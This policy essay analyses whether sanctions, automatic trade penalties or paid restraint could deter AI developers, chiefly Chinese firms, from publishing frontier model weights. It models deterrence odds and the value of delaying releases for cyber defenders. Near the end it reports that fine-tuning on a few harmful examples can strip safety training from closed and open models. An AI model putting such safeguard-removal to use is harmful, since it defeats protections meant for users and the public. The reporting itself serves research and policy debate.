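The five developers' decisions would be somewhat correlated, however, because they would all be judging whether the same sender was serious. Suppose the threat is equally likely to look serious or empty, and that each developer holds back with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all five hold back rises from 33 to 44 percent. If all five always made the same choice, that chance would be 80 percent.

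Beijing could stop all the Chinese developers by banning publication, so the sender would have to persuade only Beijing. The estimated chance of doing so is 8 percent. Threatening five companies separately gives about the same chance of stopping them all if p, the chance of deterring each one, is 0.6, since 0.6 to the fifth power is 0.08. The sender would do better to threaten the companies if it could deter each of them more reliably than that and Beijing did not interfere. But Beijing could tell them all to ignore the threat or have a state laboratory publish a model.

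The same reasoning applies to the length of a delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the wait until somebody obtains a substitute for a withheld model, whether through theft, distillation, a rival's release or independent work. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding each month and the routes are independent, their rates add up. Applied to five developers who would each take two years on average to publish a comparable model, this gives an average wait of about five months for the first release. The model leaves out shocks that help every developer at once, such as a new training method, which could bring several releases close together.

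### Carrying out the threat after publication

Sanctions imposed after the weights are published cost the sender money and cannot undo the release. The developer knows this in advance and may expect the sender not to follow through. The sender's main reason to impose them anyway is to discourage the next release, though it may also want to weaken the target or satisfy voters.

In a hypothetical example, sanctions would cost the sender $10 billion, and the developer's next release would cause the sender $30 billion of harm. If imposing the sanctions lowered the chance of that release from 90 to 70 percent, the sender would avoid $6 billion of harm on average, which is less than the sanctions would cost. The sender would therefore do better not to impose them, and a developer that could work this out would release its weights despite the threat.

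The problem is worse with several developers. If five of them each have a 20 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. Punishing one so severely that it never publishes again would lower that to 59 percent, which is worth about $2.5 billion to the sender. The punishment would be worthwhile only if it also deterred the other four. It might do so, and a sender that expected a long series of releases would have more reason to punish the first developer severely to deter the rest.

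A sender that wants to weaken a rival has no such difficulty in making its threats believable, because it would be glad to impose the sanctions anyway. For the same reason, the rival will doubt that holding back would spare it. In the inequality for a target's decision, p should therefore be the chance of sanctions if the target publishes minus the chance if it does not. In the earlier example, an ally facing a 50 percent chance of sanctions that would cost it $20 billion gave way, because yielding would cost it $7 billion. If it expected a 20 percent chance of the same sanctions even after complying, publishing would add only 30 percentage points to the risk, an expected cost of $6 billion, and the ally would publish.

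The November 2026 rule on overseas computing power applies to Chinese companies whatever they do with their weights. A threat to tighten the rule would need to come with a believable promise not to tighten it if the companies complied. The United States has given China little reason to trust such a promise, which is a serious weakness in the American position.

### Penalties that take effect automatically

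Trager and colleagues suggest writing the trade restrictions into each member's domestic law as a condition of certification. Governments usually need the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer that the others bear the cost. If the penalties were already law, governments would instead need the political will to stop them.

They acknowledge two drawbacks. Such an agreement would be harder to start, because governments would have to accept the cost in advance. And if a country with a large market left, others might follow until the requirement, or the whole agreement, collapsed.

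Their supporting evidence comes from treaties and regulation, not from sanctions cases. They report that similar requirements have worked well in parts of shipping regulation, where foreign ports may detain or turn away the ships of a country that neglects international standards. They also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties tied to trade or finance were more likely to achieve their aims. However, the review is titled "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

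Rules are also easier to enforce in shipping and aviation than in AI. A port that turns away an unsafe ship protects itself, so it has a reason to enforce the rule even if the ship's owner never reforms. Similarly, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed. But a country that refuses imports from China after the release of a dangerous model is no safer from the model, because anyone can still download it. The import ban has the same credibility problem as any other sanction, and legislators can repeal it if they find it too expensive.

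The record of American sanctions laws is mixed. The best evidence in their favour is Miller's work on the nonproliferation laws of the 1970s, which seem to have deterred countries that depended on the United States. But a mandatory penalty did not stop India or Pakistan from testing nuclear devices in 1998, and presidents avoided the formal finding on China's M-11 missiles that would have triggered heavier sanctions. An automatic penalty is likely to deter a country that depends on the United States and has not yet published frontier models. It is much less likely to deter China, which does not depend on the United States in that way and already publishes them.

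### Paying for restraint

When the forbidden act cannot be undone, a threat to end a reward is more credible than a threat to impose a penalty. The sender could pay a developer or its government in instalments for as long as the weights stayed private. If somebody published them, the sender would save money by stopping the payments, so the developer would have no reason to doubt that they would end. The developer would still publish if publication was worth more than the remaining instalments, but the commercial value of a release usually falls as competitors catch up, so the payments could fall too.

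The statistical evidence on how well rewards work is weak. Morgan and colleagues found evidence of a reward in only about 3 percent of the cases they checked, and they warn that senders may have offered rewards in the others too. In Bapat and colleagues' study, adding a reward to a threat had a significant benefit in only about half of the models. Individual cases are somewhat more encouraging. Israel partly froze its settlements in return for loan guarantees, and North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and the promise of reactors, though that agreement later collapsed.

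Rewards can also go to third countries. *Bystander on the Fence* (Morgan and Xia, 2026) models sanctions on Russian oil with three players: the countries imposing them, Russia, and a bystander that either side can try to win over. The model fits the data best if China, India and Russia cooperated. Morgan and Xia calculate that the sanctions could have been about 70 percent more effective if China and India had acted independently or the sanctioning countries had made them a better offer. That figure measures economic pressure, which might not have changed Russia's policy. But it suggests that a government threatening to cut off computing power could gain a lot by compensating countries that supply chipmaking equipment or host data centres.

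Morgan and Xia also show that the sender can sometimes let the target win the bystander's support. If the target has to pay heavily for it, the payment does the damage the sender wanted. Chinese companies that had to pay much more for computing power abroad would be in this position, though they could still publish whatever they trained with it.

The most obvious reward for a Chinese developer is access to advanced chips, but these could help it train a more dangerous model. Scher and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this risk. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so chips with slow connections are far more useful for running models than for training. Under their agreement, members could keep using AI chips as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing. A sender could similarly offer supervised computing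 power for serving customers. This might appeal to companies such as Moonshot, since a shortage of chips for serving users is one reason to publish weights.

If the sender paid a developer to hold back its weights, however, other developers might announce plans to publish to get paid too, and the sender would have trouble telling which of them really intended to publish.

### What a delay could be worth

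The calculation for several developers is too strict if the purpose of a limit is to gain time, because it counts the limit as a failure as soon as one model is released. Cyber defenders are better off if they have six months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same model, even though everyone eventually gets it.

Commey sets out when such a head start works. Selected defenders receive the model first, and they must install their protections before the public release and before capable attackers obtain a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the release comes after τ years, the chance of success is

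[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

Commey's baseline value for λ is 0.95, meaning sophisticated attackers need a little over a year on average. With a six-month delay, defenders who take three months on average would have a 74 percent chance of finishing in time. If they took a year on average, the chance would be 32 percent. The inputs are illustrative, but the comparison shows that a delay is worth much more when defenders are ready to use it.

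Delaying a release also does most to restrain people with few resources. A state agency may be able to steal the weights or build its own model, while an amateur can mostly only wait. The delay may even favour sophisticated attackers over ordinary defenders, if the attackers find substitutes faster.

A second argument for optimism is that few organizations can train frontier models, because training requires thousands of specialized chips and rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier development. They also estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, but that a joint American and Chinese pause could last a couple of years before anyone else caught up, even without worldwide enforcement. These 2025 estimates concern development, but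 the same companies would decide whether to publish the weights.

This advantage shrinks with time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligent AI on widely available hardware. A limit enforced through chips might therefore hold back a particular capability for some years, but probably not for decades.

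China might also want a limit for its own reasons. Trager and colleagues note that the five permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in keeping smaller actors from threatening them with open models. In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials discussed restricting foreign access to their country's best models. If Beijing decided that open frontier models endangered China, the United States would no longer need to coerce it, and the two could turn to pressuring third states, where the estimate is 53 percent instead of 8. American threats could make that decision harder, since Beijing would not want to seem to be giving in.

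### The case against suppressing open models

Some critics object to the aim of limiting releases. Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies also signed the July 2026 industry letter defending open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Quartz (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safety tests for all capable models, open or closed, and thought protectionist bans would not address his most serious security concerns.

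In its statement on open weights, Anthropic argues instead for denying Chinese companies the means to build frontier models, by limiting their access to chips and acting against large-scale distillation. It says that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation lets Chinese companies come within a few months of the American frontier. This approach does not depend on anyone's promise to withhold a model. It would also benefit Anthropic commercially by weakening competitors that sell cheaper models.

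Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more concerned about countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. Elsewhere, people can download a small open model and adapt it to their own language and institutions, or send their data to a foreign company. If sanctions cut off the supply of open models, Gomes expects some of those users to move to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. Gomes proposes instead to build safeguards into the chips that run the models, under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, though this would do little about chips already in use.

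Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable. In one experiment, researchers removed the safety training from a closed OpenAI model by retraining it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, through a service OpenAI offered to customers. OpenAI can monitor or withdraw that service, but nobody can monitor or withdraw a copy of a model on a stranger's computer. The experiment is a good argument for regulating closed models too, but a weaker one for publishing the most dangerous models.

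These objections are strongest against a limit that covers every model near the frontier. A narrower rule could cover only models that scored above a threshold on a published test of, say, their ability to attack computer networks. Such a rule might have allowed the release of Kimi K3, whose cyber capabilities are comparatively weak. The test would have to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes. Under this rule, a developer could publish most of its models without risking sanctions, and the sender would have fewer threats to carry out.
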